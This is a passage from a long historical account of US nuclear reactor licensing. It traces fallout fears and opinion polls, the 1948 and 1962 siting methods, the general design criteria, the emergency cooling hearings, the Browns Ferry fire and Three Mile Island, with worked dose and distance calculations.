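Mitchell was right that the rule would be hard to repeal. It was still in force in November 2026, when the House of Representatives passed the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act. The bill would end mandatory hearings on uncontested applications to build or operate a reactor, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. People whose interests were affected could still request a hearing. A proposed Senate amendment, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also has a section on "Updating Hearing Procedures" for nuclear licensing.

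The argument for repeal is stronger than it was in 1957, when a hearing was one of the few ways to get the experts' reasoning out of the AEC's files. Today the ACRS must publish its reports whether or not there is a hearing. But repeal would remove one occasion when the staff must defend its review to someone who did not write it. The House passed a companion bill that would also let the ACRS decline to review matters that do not merit its attention. If both became law, a routine application that nobody opposed might get neither a hearing nor a full outside review.

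The NRC is also speeding up contested hearings, which have often taken years. Under a rule it finalized in October 2026, it aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will now start soon after the NRC accepts an objection as worth hearing, rather than after the staff finishes its technical review. That should save months, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's final conclusions.

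## Fear of fallout and public attitudes to reactors

Fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a nuclear weapons test, probably doesn't explain why the government reviewed reactors so early. The AEC's experts had been reviewing reactors since 1947, when most Americans had never heard of fallout. In 1957 many people were worried about fallout, and a damaged reactor can release the same fission products as a bomb, but few people followed the Fermi hearing that year.

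### Radium and the first dose limits

Experts had reason to fear radiation before anyone built a reactor. In the 1920s, workers who painted watch dials with radium licked their brushes to a point, and some fell ill and died. Doctors prescribed radium water for complaints from acne to heart disease. Radium settles in the bones and is almost impossible to remove. In 1934 an American committee of specialists recommended a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day for people who worked with radiation. The roentgen is a unit of exposure to X-rays and similar rays.

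The name implied that smaller doses were harmless. Experiments on fruit flies cast doubt on this, because even a little radiation could cause mutations that the flies' offspring inherited. After the war the specialists, by then called the National Committee on Radiation Protection, changed the term to "maximum permissible dose". By 1948 they had agreed to halve the limit.

The people who first reviewed reactors therefore had casualties to learn from, though none from a power plant. They knew what radioactive material could do inside the body, but not how likely a reactor was to release it or how much would escape.

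### Bravo and the *Lucky Dragon*

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. High levels of fallout covered an area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 80 to 90 miles away. The crew suffered burns, nausea and hair loss, and one man died within six months. Mazuzan and Walker think the more likely cause of death was hepatitis from a blood transfusion that doctors gave him for radiation sickness.

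The AEC at first called the test "routine". It prepared a report on fallout, but other officials, especially Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, delayed its release until February 1955. By then the physicist Ralph Lapp had worked out the fallout pattern from Japanese data and a speech by Commissioner Willard Libby, and published it.

Strauss was confident the agency was right about the risks. In early 1955 he asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent study, and more than a hundred scientists took part. They reported on 12 June 1956, six days after the ACRS sent its letter about the Fermi reactor. They concluded that Americans had so far received much less radiation from fallout than from X-rays and natural sources. But they wanted to keep all exposures as low as possible, because "from the point of view of genetics, they are all bad".

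The scientists thought a major accident "highly unlikely in a properly designed reactor", but they were concerned about radioactive waste and the gases that plants might release in normal operation. Many newspapers emphasized the dangers, and doctors complained that patients were refusing X-rays they needed.

### Whether small doses do harm

Chet Holifield chaired the Joint Committee's hearings on fallout in May and June 1957. The scientists who testified agreed that any dose of radiation could damage genes, but disagreed about whether any dose could also cause cancer or whether there was a threshold below which radiation did the exposed person no harm.

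If harm is proportional to dose, then

expected cases = *N* × *D* × *r*

where *N* is the number of people exposed, *D* is their average dose, and *r* is the risk from each unit of dose. If there is a threshold and everyone stays below it, the answer is zero. To use an invented figure, an extra risk of one in a million would hardly matter to any one person, but it would mean 170 cases in a population of 170 million. A. H. Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, made this general point at the hearings. AEC officials had compared fallout with the risks of driving or swimming, and he replied that people chose to drive and swim but had no choice about fallout.

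Whether small doses of radiation cause harm also mattered for reactors. WASH-740 had counted deaths only among people who received more than a lethal dose, but if harm is proportional to dose, a thin radioactive cloud that drifts over many people can still cause cancers years later.

The hearings did not settle the dispute. In 1962 the Federal Radiation Council, a new body of cabinet secretaries and agency heads, published the government's first rough estimate of the harm from fallout. The council attributed about 40 of the country's 1.7 million deaths a year to tests up to 1961, and expected 110 serious birth defects over thirty years. Nobody could have checked the figure of 40 by counting deaths, because the total normally varies by much more than that from year to year.

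### How the AEC lost trust

Most scientists agreed with the AEC that fallout was not yet a major danger to health, and even its critics praised the research it paid for. Mazuzan and Walker blame the AEC's loss of credibility on its habit of interpreting the evidence in the most reassuring way. At the 1957 hearings, Lapp quoted one official who had said that fallout would have to increase "by a million" to do harm, and another who had denied that the tests had "the slightest possible effect" on people. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on radiation and genes, thought officials should admit the damage and then argue that the tests were worth it. Holifield later wrote that the AEC's party line was to "play it down".

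In early 1959 scientists found rising levels of strontium 90 in milk and wheat. Strontium 90 is a fission product that collects in bones, as radium does. That March, Senator Clinton Anderson released letters showing that officials disagreed about how long fallout stayed in the upper atmosphere. The AEC had estimated seven years, the Defense Department now thought two, and Libby suggested four. Libby said the difference hardly mattered, and for the decay of strontium 90 he had a point. Half of it decays in 28 years, so the share left when it landed would be

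(1/2)^(2/28) ≈ 95 percent

after two years and 84 percent after seven. A faster fall would, however, bring more of it down at once. In any case, the government had kept the letters secret, so the AEC again appeared to be hiding bad news, as it had with the ACRS's letter on Fermi.

President Eisenhower responded in August 1959 by creating the Federal Radiation Council and asking the health department to interpret radiation data for the public. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, told his staff that these changes would not affect anything the AEC was doing. The dispute had ended the AEC's role as the government's main voice on fallout, but the agency still licensed reactors.

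When the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in September 1961, the new spokesmen, the Public Health Service and the council, gave much the same assurances as the AEC had, and critics again accused the government of evasion. The AEC's double role was therefore only part of the problem, because officials were also reluctant to share their doubts. In February 1961 Charles Dunham, the AEC's head of biology and medicine, had told President Kennedy that if testing had continued at the 1958 rate, "civilized man would have been in trouble", which no AEC spokesman had ever said in public.

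The AEC was more open in 1963. Harold Knapp, who had worked on its staff, calculated that children near the Nevada test site had received far more iodine 131 from milk than anyone had realized. One AEC official opposed publishing the study, partly because it would raise questions about the tests. The AEC published it anyway, with the reviewers' criticisms. It could have published the revision of WASH-740 the same way two years later.

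### What pollsters asked

Pollsters asked about fallout and nuclear power separately. In the table below, the fallout polls come from Mazuzan and Walker, and the nuclear power polls come from HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, an article based on the Roper Center's archive of opinion surveys.

| Date | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | When will industry put atomic power to everyday use? | Within 10 years 48%, in 11 to 50 years 22%, don't know 26% |
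| April 1955 | What is fallout from a hydrogen bomb? | 17% knew |
| May 1957 | Is fallout a real danger? | Yes 52%, no 28%, don't know 20% |
| 1957 | Will nuclear power benefit mankind? | Almost sure to 20%, could if we learn to use it wisely 56%, doubtful or certain that we will not use it wisely 14% |
| December 1961 | Is there enough fallout in the air now to be a danger? | Yes 21%, no 61% |
| 1964 | Will nuclear power turn out to be a benefit or a curse? | Benefit 45%, curse 28%, both or neither 14%, don't know 13% |

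Polls found 14 percent opposed to nuclear power in 1957 and 28 percent in 1964, but the questions differed too much to show that opposition doubled. The 1957 question offered a cautious middle answer, which more than half the respondents chose, while pollsters in 1964 asked for a verdict. HuffPost also gives no sample sizes. The timing of a poll could also affect the results, and pollsters asked the December 1961 question after iodine levels in milk had returned to normal.

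None of these questions mentioned a reactor accident or a plant near the respondent's home, and someone who called nuclear power a curse may have been thinking of bombs. The polls are good evidence that most people did not reject the technology, but little evidence of how people would have reacted to a reactor in their own town.

### Review came before the fear

Teller's committee and the AEC's hazards reports came before the Bravo test. Eisenhower asked Congress for the new atomic law a month before the test and signed it some months afterward, but Congress had shown little alarm about reactors. Price published his draft licensing rules in April 1955, when only 17 percent of the public could say what fallout was.

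Fear of nuclear war influenced the 1954 Act by making officials want more reactors rather than stricter review. Walker and Wellock write that as hydrogen bombs made the arms race more frightening, American leaders became more eager to show that atomic energy could be used for good. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war and said atomic energy could become "a great boon".

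State leaders wanted reactors too. In July 1955, more than a year after Bravo, a committee appointed by New England's governors recommended that the region build a reactor "at the earliest opportunity". By 1956, five of the New England states had passed laws based on the committee's report. Mazuzan and Walker also found that the Fermi dispute, the indemnity law and the siting rules attracted far less public attention than fallout did.

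Fear of fallout most plausibly influenced reactor licensing through Congress. Anderson and Holifield questioned the AEC's honesty about fallout in 1957, while they were working on the bill that required public hearings and the publication of ACRS reports. Their distrust over fallout may have strengthened their case for openness about reactors. But Anderson had already ordered the study behind those reforms in 1956 because of the Fermi reactor, so fallout was at most a secondary reason.

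Fear had a clearer effect on the limits for routine exposure. In 1957 the National Committee on Radiation Protection cut the limit for workers from about 15 rems a year to an average of 5. (A rem measures the biological effect of radiation, and for X-rays it equals one roentgen.) The specialists were responding to the National Academy's report and to what they called "public clamor". The AEC applied the new limit to licensed companies from 1961 and set a limit one-tenth as high for people outside the plants. The AEC probably had to change little in practice, because Libby had told Strauss in 1956 that "we now live within this new limit anyhow". The limits did not help reviewers judge how likely a reactor was to have an accident.

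### Ravenswood and Bodega Bay

Public opposition first stopped reactors in the early 1960s. Consolidated Edison wanted to build one at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City, and Pacific Gas and Electric planned another at Bodega Bay, on the California coast near the San Andreas fault. Residents protested against Ravenswood in 1963 and Bodega Bay in 1963 and 1964. Neither company built its plant, and Walker and Wellock write that the protests played "a vital role" in ending both projects.

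They also connect the protests to fallout, because these were the first widespread objections to nuclear plants and came soon after the fallout debate. The timing fits, but both sites were unusual. Ravenswood was inside New York City, whereas Consolidated Edison's earlier reactor, at Indian Point, was well outside it. People could object to a reactor in the city, or to one beside an earthquake fault, without having heard of strontium 90. Nobody intervened at the June 1961 hearing on Yankee, which had an isolated site, although the public had been worrying about fallout for years by then.

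Protests against radioactive waste disposal are better evidence that the fallout debate changed attitudes. The AEC had let licensees dump low-level waste in the ocean for more than ten years, but citizens began to protest only after the fallout debate.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in the summer of 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and fallout soon ceased to be a major public issue. The campaign at Bodega Bay continued into 1964. The immediate alarm had passed by then, so if fallout contributed to the campaign, it did so through a lasting suspicion of radiation and official assurances. The AEC afterward informally ruled out reactors in city centers.

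### What later surveys found

*Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) reviewed about 230 American surveys and relied most on questions that national firms had repeated over several years. Support for building more plants in the country held steady from the mid-1970s until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But support for a plant near the respondent's home had been falling since the early 1970s, and by 1981 most people opposed one.

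When interviewers asked opponents for their reasons, most mentioned safety, and reactor accidents came up most often. Rankin and colleagues also describe a statistical analysis, based on one national survey, of how strongly different beliefs predicted people's views on a plant within five miles. Worry about reactor safety predicted those views three to four times as strongly as worry about waste. The belief that the country needed nuclear power to escape dependence on Arab oil was almost as strong a predictor as worry about safety.

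The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, reviewed the research in *Nuclear Cognition* (2022). It concluded that the benefits people see in nuclear energy predict their support better than their fears do, and that opinion over the decades has followed worries about energy shortages. The two reviews differ less than they seem to, because people may judge a nearby plant mainly by its dangers and national energy policy mainly by its benefits. *Nuclear Cognition* also finds that few people have strong opinions about nuclear energy, and that where the public has divided over it, political leaders divided first.

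## From distance rules to written design criteria

The first general rule for American reactors concerned distance. By 1948 Teller's Reactor Safeguard Committee had worked out how much land the owner of a reactor should control around it. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the formula was

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *R* is the radius of this exclusion area in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The members imagined an accident at a reactor with no containment, in which half of the fission products escaped in a cloud. They allowed for the weather and for the time people would need to leave, and set *R* at the distance where someone would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose.

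For a research reactor of 10 thermal megawatts, or 10,000 kilowatts, the square root is 100 and the radius is one mile. A 1,000-megawatt electric plant produces about 3,000 thermal megawatts and would need a radius of 17 miles. The area grows in direct proportion to power, so the small reactor needs about three square miles and the large one more than 900, nearly the land area of Rhode Island. Even Indian Point, at 585 thermal megawatts, would have needed a radius of 7.6 miles, or more than 180 square miles, within commuting distance of New York City. Utilities wanted plants close to their customers to save on transmission lines, and none could have bought that much land near a city.

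### Containment in place of distance

At West Milton, New York, the AEC was building a submarine reactor 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. General Electric's designers got around the formula by enclosing the reactor in a large steel shell. Argonne then put a research reactor near Chicago inside a gastight concrete building, and Westinghouse included a containment structure at Shippingport.

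In February 1956 Kenneth Fields told the Joint Committee that "safe containment" would probably replace or supplement isolation. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether it would be wiser to keep reactors away from people. Willard Libby replied that the AEC could accept a site near a densely populated area if the containment would not release a significant amount of radioactive material. He still expected a "reasonable distance" between reactors and large cities, but engineers would have to judge what was reasonable.

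Nobody had worked out how much a containment should reduce the required distance between a reactor and the public. This became a problem in 1958, when a rural cooperative wanted to build a 58-megawatt (thermal) reactor near the town of Elk River, Minnesota. The cooperative calculated that after a complete meltdown, iodine leaking from the containment would give a person at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 4,800 rems in eight hours. The AEC's staff and the ACRS both worried that accepting this figure would set far too lax a standard. They approved the site anyway, on condition that the containment met its leakage limit and the owner acquired more land. The ACRS later discussed whether it would be acceptable for 25 people to receive such a dose, but reached no conclusion.

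### The fight over numbers

After Elk River, Clifford Beck, who headed the Hazards Evaluation Branch, drafted the first siting rules. When an ACRS member described a formula he was studying, a colleague interrupted to say that such a calculation would not be feasible in his lifetime. Beck settled for a list of factors and a few distances. Exclusion areas would extend at least a quarter mile. For large reactors, they would extend half to three-quarters of a mile, and the reactors would be 10 to 20 miles from large cities.

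The AEC published the proposal in May 1959, and industry attacked it as both too vague and too rigid. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked whether Dresden counted as a large reactor, since it would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison did not want to be "tied down to figures" that might soon be out of date. The AEC withdrew the proposal. Its *Notice of Proposed Guides* later gave two reasons for the opposition: a regulation would contain arbitrary limits, and there was too little experimental data to support specific criteria.

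But having no rule also caused complaints. The AEC's staff informally turned down a site for a small reactor at Jamestown, New York, and city officials protested that the requirements had changed since they first discussed the plan in 1959. The Joint Committee took up their case, and in April 1960 John McCone, the AEC's chairman, promised that new siting requirements would come soon.

Beck's next draft contained much more arithmetic, and this time the ACRS objected. Its chairman, Leslie Silverman, wrote that nobody could prove the numbers by experiment and that the public might think them more certain than they were. The committee suggested that Beck publish his method in a technical journal instead. Beck admitted that the numbers were partly arbitrary but preferred them to a process with no published method. He also expected applicants to do more research to "beat the system" by showing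 that their reactors were safer than the assumptions implied.

In early 1961 the two sides agreed to call the document a guide instead of a rule. The Atomic Industrial Forum then rewrote it to put less weight on distance and more on engineered safeguards, the equipment that prevents or limits a release. Mazuzan and Walker found whole passages of the Forum's version in the final text.

### The site criteria of 1962

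The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) became Part 100 of its regulations. An applicant had to assume a major release of fission products from the core and then work out three distances:

- The exclusion area had to be large enough that a person at its edge would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours.
- Around it lay the low population zone, with few enough residents that the authorities could probably evacuate or shelter them. A person at its outer edge had to stay within the same two limits during the entire passage of the radioactive cloud.
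- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of this zone.

The 25 rem figure matched the dose that specialists thought a radiation worker could receive once in a lifetime, in an emergency. Specialists had not agreed on a similar figure for the thyroid, so the 300 rem limit was arbitrary, and a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued for a limit half as high. The AEC wrote that both numbers were reference values for comparing sites, on the assumption that an accident was extremely unlikely, and that neither was an acceptable dose for the public. It called the document an "interim guide" because there was too little experience to set detailed standards.

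Regulators compromised by planning for the "maximum credible accident", the most harmful one that a single failure or mistake could cause. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from a city, while trusting every safety device to work would have allowed them anywhere. In the maximum credible accident for a water-cooled reactor, a main pipe would break, the water would flash into steam and the fuel would melt, but the containment would hold.

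DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) quantified this accident in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, a report engineers call TID-14844. They assumed that the containment would receive all of the noble gases, such as xenon; half of the halogens, the chemical family that includes iodine; and 1 percent of the solids. They also assumed that half of the released iodine would stick to surfaces inside, that the building would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day, and that a slow wind would carry the leak steadily in one direction.

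Dresden, at 630 thermal megawatts, shows how the method works. After a long run, its core would hold about 25,100 curies of iodine 131 for each megawatt, or 15.8 million curies. Half would leave the core and half of that would stay in the air, so about 4 million curies could leak. In two hours the building would release

4,000,000 × 0.001 × 2/24 ≈ 330 curies

With the other forms of iodine included, a person 1,000 meters downwind would receive about 0.355 rem to the thyroid for each megawatt, or 224 rem in all. In this model the dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, so it reaches the limit of 300 rem at

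1,000 × (224/300)^(2/3) ≈ 820 meters

or about half a mile. That was the actual size of Dresden's exclusion area.

The table compares the old formula with the results DiNunno and colleagues published for five plants, including Pathfinder, a small plant in South Dakota. All distances are in miles.

| Plant | Thermal megawatts | Exclusion distance, 1948 formula | Exclusion distance, 1962 method | Actual exclusion distance | Distance to population center, 1962 method | Actual distance to population center |
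|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 | 7.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.9 | 14 |
| Indian Point | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 9.4 | 17 |
| Yankee | 485 | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 21 |
| Pathfinder | 203 | 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Piqua | 48 | 2.2 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 1.8 | 27 |

The 1962 method cut Dresden's exclusion distance by a factor of about sixteen, mainly because it assumed a working containment. DiNunno and colleagues thought their other assumptions were cautious. At most sites, for instance, the weather would usually dilute the radioactive cloud at least five times more than they assumed. But they wrote that if the containment failed at the start, the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" worse.

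The match at Dresden is not independent evidence that the site was safe, because the method was meant to give distances "roughly reflecting current siting practices". Part 100 codified the experts' earlier judgments without testing them. It also allowed exceptions. Indian Point fell short on exclusion distance, but regulators accepted its double containment as compensation. Still, outsiders could now repeat the calculation and dispute each assumption. The Atomic Energy Commission's press release *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962) described one purpose of the guides as letting companies, local officials and the public know what the agency considered.

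### From 200 to 1,000 megawatts

Within a few years, much larger reactors cast doubt on the assumption that the containment would hold. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant of 515 electric megawatts at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. Utilities ordered four nuclear units in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers promised that bigger plants would produce cheaper power, and their designs grew from 500 electric megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, while the plants already running produced about 200 or less. Walker and Wellock call this scaling up "design by extrapolation", which manufacturers had used for coal plants since the early 1950s.

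A larger core produces more leftover heat after shutdown. A plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts produces about 210 megawatts of it at first, compared with 44 at Dresden. Manufacturers did not enlarge their containments to match, so each cubic foot of the building would have to absorb more heat and pressure.

The ACRS first worried about the steel pressure vessel around the core. In 1965 the committee questioned the makers of a second, much larger reactor at Dresden, and a General Electric representative conceded that the containment could not withstand a complete break of the vessel (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The committee approved the plant because of its rural site. Although it thought such a break very unlikely, it wrote to the AEC that November asking for better inspection and for designs that could survive a broken vessel. One industry representative complained, "We always have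 to prove—they can just think, opine." The AEC nevertheless issued stricter criteria for making and inspecting vessels in 1967. By the following summer the ACRS was largely satisfied with the progress on both, but it saw less progress on designs that could survive a break.

### If the core melted

In June 1966 the committee was reviewing a third reactor at Dresden, identical to the second. Its members asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither the utility nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor, a scenario engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome". The fuel might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release substances that could explode.

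The committee held up this application and one for a second reactor at Indian Point, designed to produce 916 megawatts of electricity. General Electric added a system to flood the core with water. Westinghouse, which was building the Indian Point reactor, improved its emergency cooling too and proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel, but did not present it as a proven safeguard. Both companies relied on keeping the core from melting.

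The ACRS approved the two plants in August and drafted a strongly worded letter calling for better emergency cooling and, within about two years, designs that could withstand a meltdown even if that cooling failed. The commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. Their chairman, Glenn Seaborg, feared it would harm the industry and offered to set up a task force instead. Some committee members protested that they had agreed to the permits only because the letter would go out with them, but the committee agreed not to send it.

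William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge, led the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned the ACRS that a group with this membership might be too optimistic. The AEC wanted a report in about two months, but it took a year. Ergen and a minority of the members considered dissenting because they thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". They dropped the idea after the others agreed to revisions.

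The report came out in October 1967. The members considered a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. They thought that if emergency cooling then failed and much of the core melted, the containment might fail within hours or days. They also concluded that well-designed emergency cooling was reliable enough to prevent a meltdown.

The first conclusion undermined Part 100's assumption that the containment building would hold even if the fuel melted. Containment was no longer an independent last defense at a large plant, so the public's safety depended much more on pumps and pipes delivering water to a hot core in time. The evidence that they would do so came from small laboratory experiments. The AEC had hoped to have its large test reactor for such accidents, the Loss of Fluid Test, ready by 1965, but by the middle of that year it did not expect to run the main test until April 1969. Emergency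 cooling became the subject of long public hearings in the 1970s.

### The general design criteria

Part 100 covered the site but contained little about how to design the plant. The AEC released a first draft of 27 general design criteria in November 1965 and proposed a longer set of 70 in July 1967. It adopted the final version in February 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50, which until then had mainly required "reasonable assurance" of safety. The appendix sets minimum requirements for water-cooled power plants, with 55 criteria in six groups: overall requirements, barriers against fission products, protection and control systems, fluid systems, containment, and the control of fuel and radioactivity.

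Some of the criteria deal with dangers that reviewers first raised at particular plants. Criterion 28 limits how much and how fast the control rods can strengthen the chain reaction. Designers must consider a rod shooting out of the core, the accident the ACRS had discussed at Connecticut Yankee. Criterion 35 requires "abundant" emergency core cooling that works even if one component fails and the plant has lost outside power. Criterion 2 requires designers to start from the worst earthquakes, floods and storms on record for the area and add a margin.

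The criteria mostly describe what a system must achieve and leave the method to the designer. Criterion 35, for example, does not specify a pump size or flow rate. The staff and the ACRS still had to judge whether a particular design was good enough, but they and the applicant now started from the same written criteria.

Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued 38 construction permits for units bigger than Oyster Creek, all before it adopted the final criteria.

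### Complaints about changing demands

Companies objected that the AEC kept adding safety requirements. The third Dresden reactor was their best example, since the AEC had already approved an identical one. In November 1966 Robert Richards of General Electric told the regulatory staff that the "recent escalation of safeguard requirements" was causing delays, extra costs and confusion over contracts. His colleague James Young suggested relaxing the requirements for equipment that limits an accident's effects in return for better emergency cooling. Beck refused, because nobody could yet treat the chance of a major accident as negligible.

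Reviews were also getting slower. A construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than eighteen months by 1970, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Over the same period, the staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection work grew about sevenfold.

The regulators' answer had not changed much since 1956, when Harold Price told the Joint Committee that the government could specify the protection each type of reactor needed only after companies had developed and proved that type. By the late 1960s most utilities had chosen water-cooled reactors, which should have made general rules easier to write, but manufacturers kept making the reactors bigger. The companies had also helped create the uncertainty they disliked by fighting fixed distances in 1959 and then persuading the AEC to make Part 100 more flexible, which left more to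 the reviewers' judgment. Still, a company that copied an approved design had good reason to expect approval, and no new accident or experiment at a plant of that kind had prompted the ACRS to change its questions.

In 1956, Fields had hoped for standards like the code for ordinary boilers. Engineers had used boilers for more than a century, and many had exploded, before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published that code in 1915. The society began work on rules for reactor vessels in 1955 and finished them in 1963. In 1967, the AEC decided that these rules were not strict enough for the new plants.

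## What the early reviews caught and missed

By the end of 1978, 81 commercial reactors had received permission to run at full power, and 70 of them were still operable, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The count includes a few government-owned plants, such as Shippingport. Adding up the operable reactors year by year gives roughly 500 reactor-years by March 1979. About half of those came in 1975 or later, because the AEC had issued 30 full-power licenses in 1973 and 1974.

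No recorded accident at these plants harmed the public with radiation before March 1979. Fuel partly melted at Fermi in 1966, but no harmful amount of radioactivity escaped. Walker and Wellock report that in 1968 routine releases from most plants contained less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of what it allowed in gases. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that if every American received the permitted dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. The AEC correctly replied that the whole country could not receive the dose permitted for someone standing at a plant's boundary all year.

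### What a clean record could prove

The Planning Research Corporation's 1965 calculation works for a clean record of any length. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, a record of *N* reactor-years without a disaster sets a 95 percent upper limit on the chance of one per reactor per year of roughly

*p* = 3 / *N*

For 500 reactor-years, that is 0.006, or about 1 in 170 per reactor per year. With 70 reactors running, that rate would mean a disaster about every two and a half years. The record alone could not rule out odds that bad, though nobody in the industry believed them.

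Even this limit favors the industry, because it counts all reactor-years equally, though many of the early ones came from plants a fifth the size of the newest.

### The emergency cooling hearings

In 1966 the ACRS warned that a large molten core might break through its containment. This was probably the most important problem the reviewers caught before an accident. It meant that the public's main protection was emergency cooling, which had not been tested at full scale. Meanwhile, the AEC had moved money from the Loss of Fluid Test, its planned experiment on the problem, to breeder reactor development, despite objections from the ACRS and the AEC's own regulatory staff.

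In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected more. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the new water from reaching the core, and it ran out through the break instead. Because the researchers had not expected this result, it cast doubt on the calculations the AEC was using to predict how a real system would perform. The test did not show that a real system would fail, since the model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its water channels were different.

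The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling before its task force had finished studying the problem. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts.

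The AEC then held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages. The AEC's experts disagreed openly about the criteria, and the agency made what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions in the final rule. The hearings forced the agency to defend its reasoning, but they came late. The agency gave 21 more reactors full-power licenses in 1972 and 1973, while the argument continued.

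### A candle at Browns Ferry

In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks near trays of electrical cables and set fire to the cables' insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected.

Regulators had required backup equipment so that a single failure would not leave a reactor without protection. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both should fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire also cuts the cables to both pumps once in every 1,000 attempts, the double failure becomes about eleven times as likely. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Regulators paid more attention to fires after the Browns Ferry fire disabled several safety systems at once in this way.

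### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, an accident began at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) called the first fault "extremely small and unimportant".

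The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the control rods shut down the chain reaction, all as designed. The valve should then have closed but stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.

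Emergency cooling started automatically. But the operators had learned to judge the amount of water in the system by the level in one tank, the pressurizer. Steam forming elsewhere pushed water up into this tank, so the level looked high while the core was losing water. The operators feared overfilling the system and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. The water soon fell below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted before anyone understood what was happening and flooded it again.

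The equipment at the center of the 1972–73 hearings had thus started working, but operators had turned it down. The Kemeny Commission concluded that regulators had concentrated on large, sudden accidents, above all the complete break of a big pipe. Such accidents happen so fast that automatic equipment has to handle them. Reviewers had paid much less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly enough for operators to help or make things worse. Part of their mistake was to assume that a plant that could survive the largest break could also survive smaller ones.

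Reviewers could have anticipated the Three Mile Island accident from earlier events at similar plants. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. At one of them, Davis-Besse in Ohio, events in September 1977 resembled the start of the later accident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but nobody acted on the warning. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and found that the NRC had known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant under its approach to licensing.

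In 1954, Senator Bricker worried that an operator might pull the wrong lever, and the AEC's staff responded with a light licensing requirement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made training and testing stricter, encouraged the use of simulators and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. It also set up an office to study reports from working plants and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles.

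### What the containment did

Reviewers had been right about containment, which they had expected of commercial reactors since the first permits. The core held 66 million curies of iodine 131, and fewer than 20 escaped from the plant. The AEC's 1962 siting method would have assumed that a quarter of the iodine was floating inside the building and that 0.1 percent of this leaked out each day:

66,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.001 = 16,500 curies

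in the first day alone. The actual release was more than 800 times smaller, largely because most of the iodine stayed in the water instead of drifting about as a gas. The method had been very cautious about this kind of accident. But it was not a full test of the reviewers' fears from 1966, since the operators restored cooling before the fuel could melt through the reactor vessel and reach the concrete.

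The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building. According to Walker and Wellock, iodine-131 levels around Three Mile Island were three times as high after the Chernobyl accident as after the accident at Three Mile Island itself.

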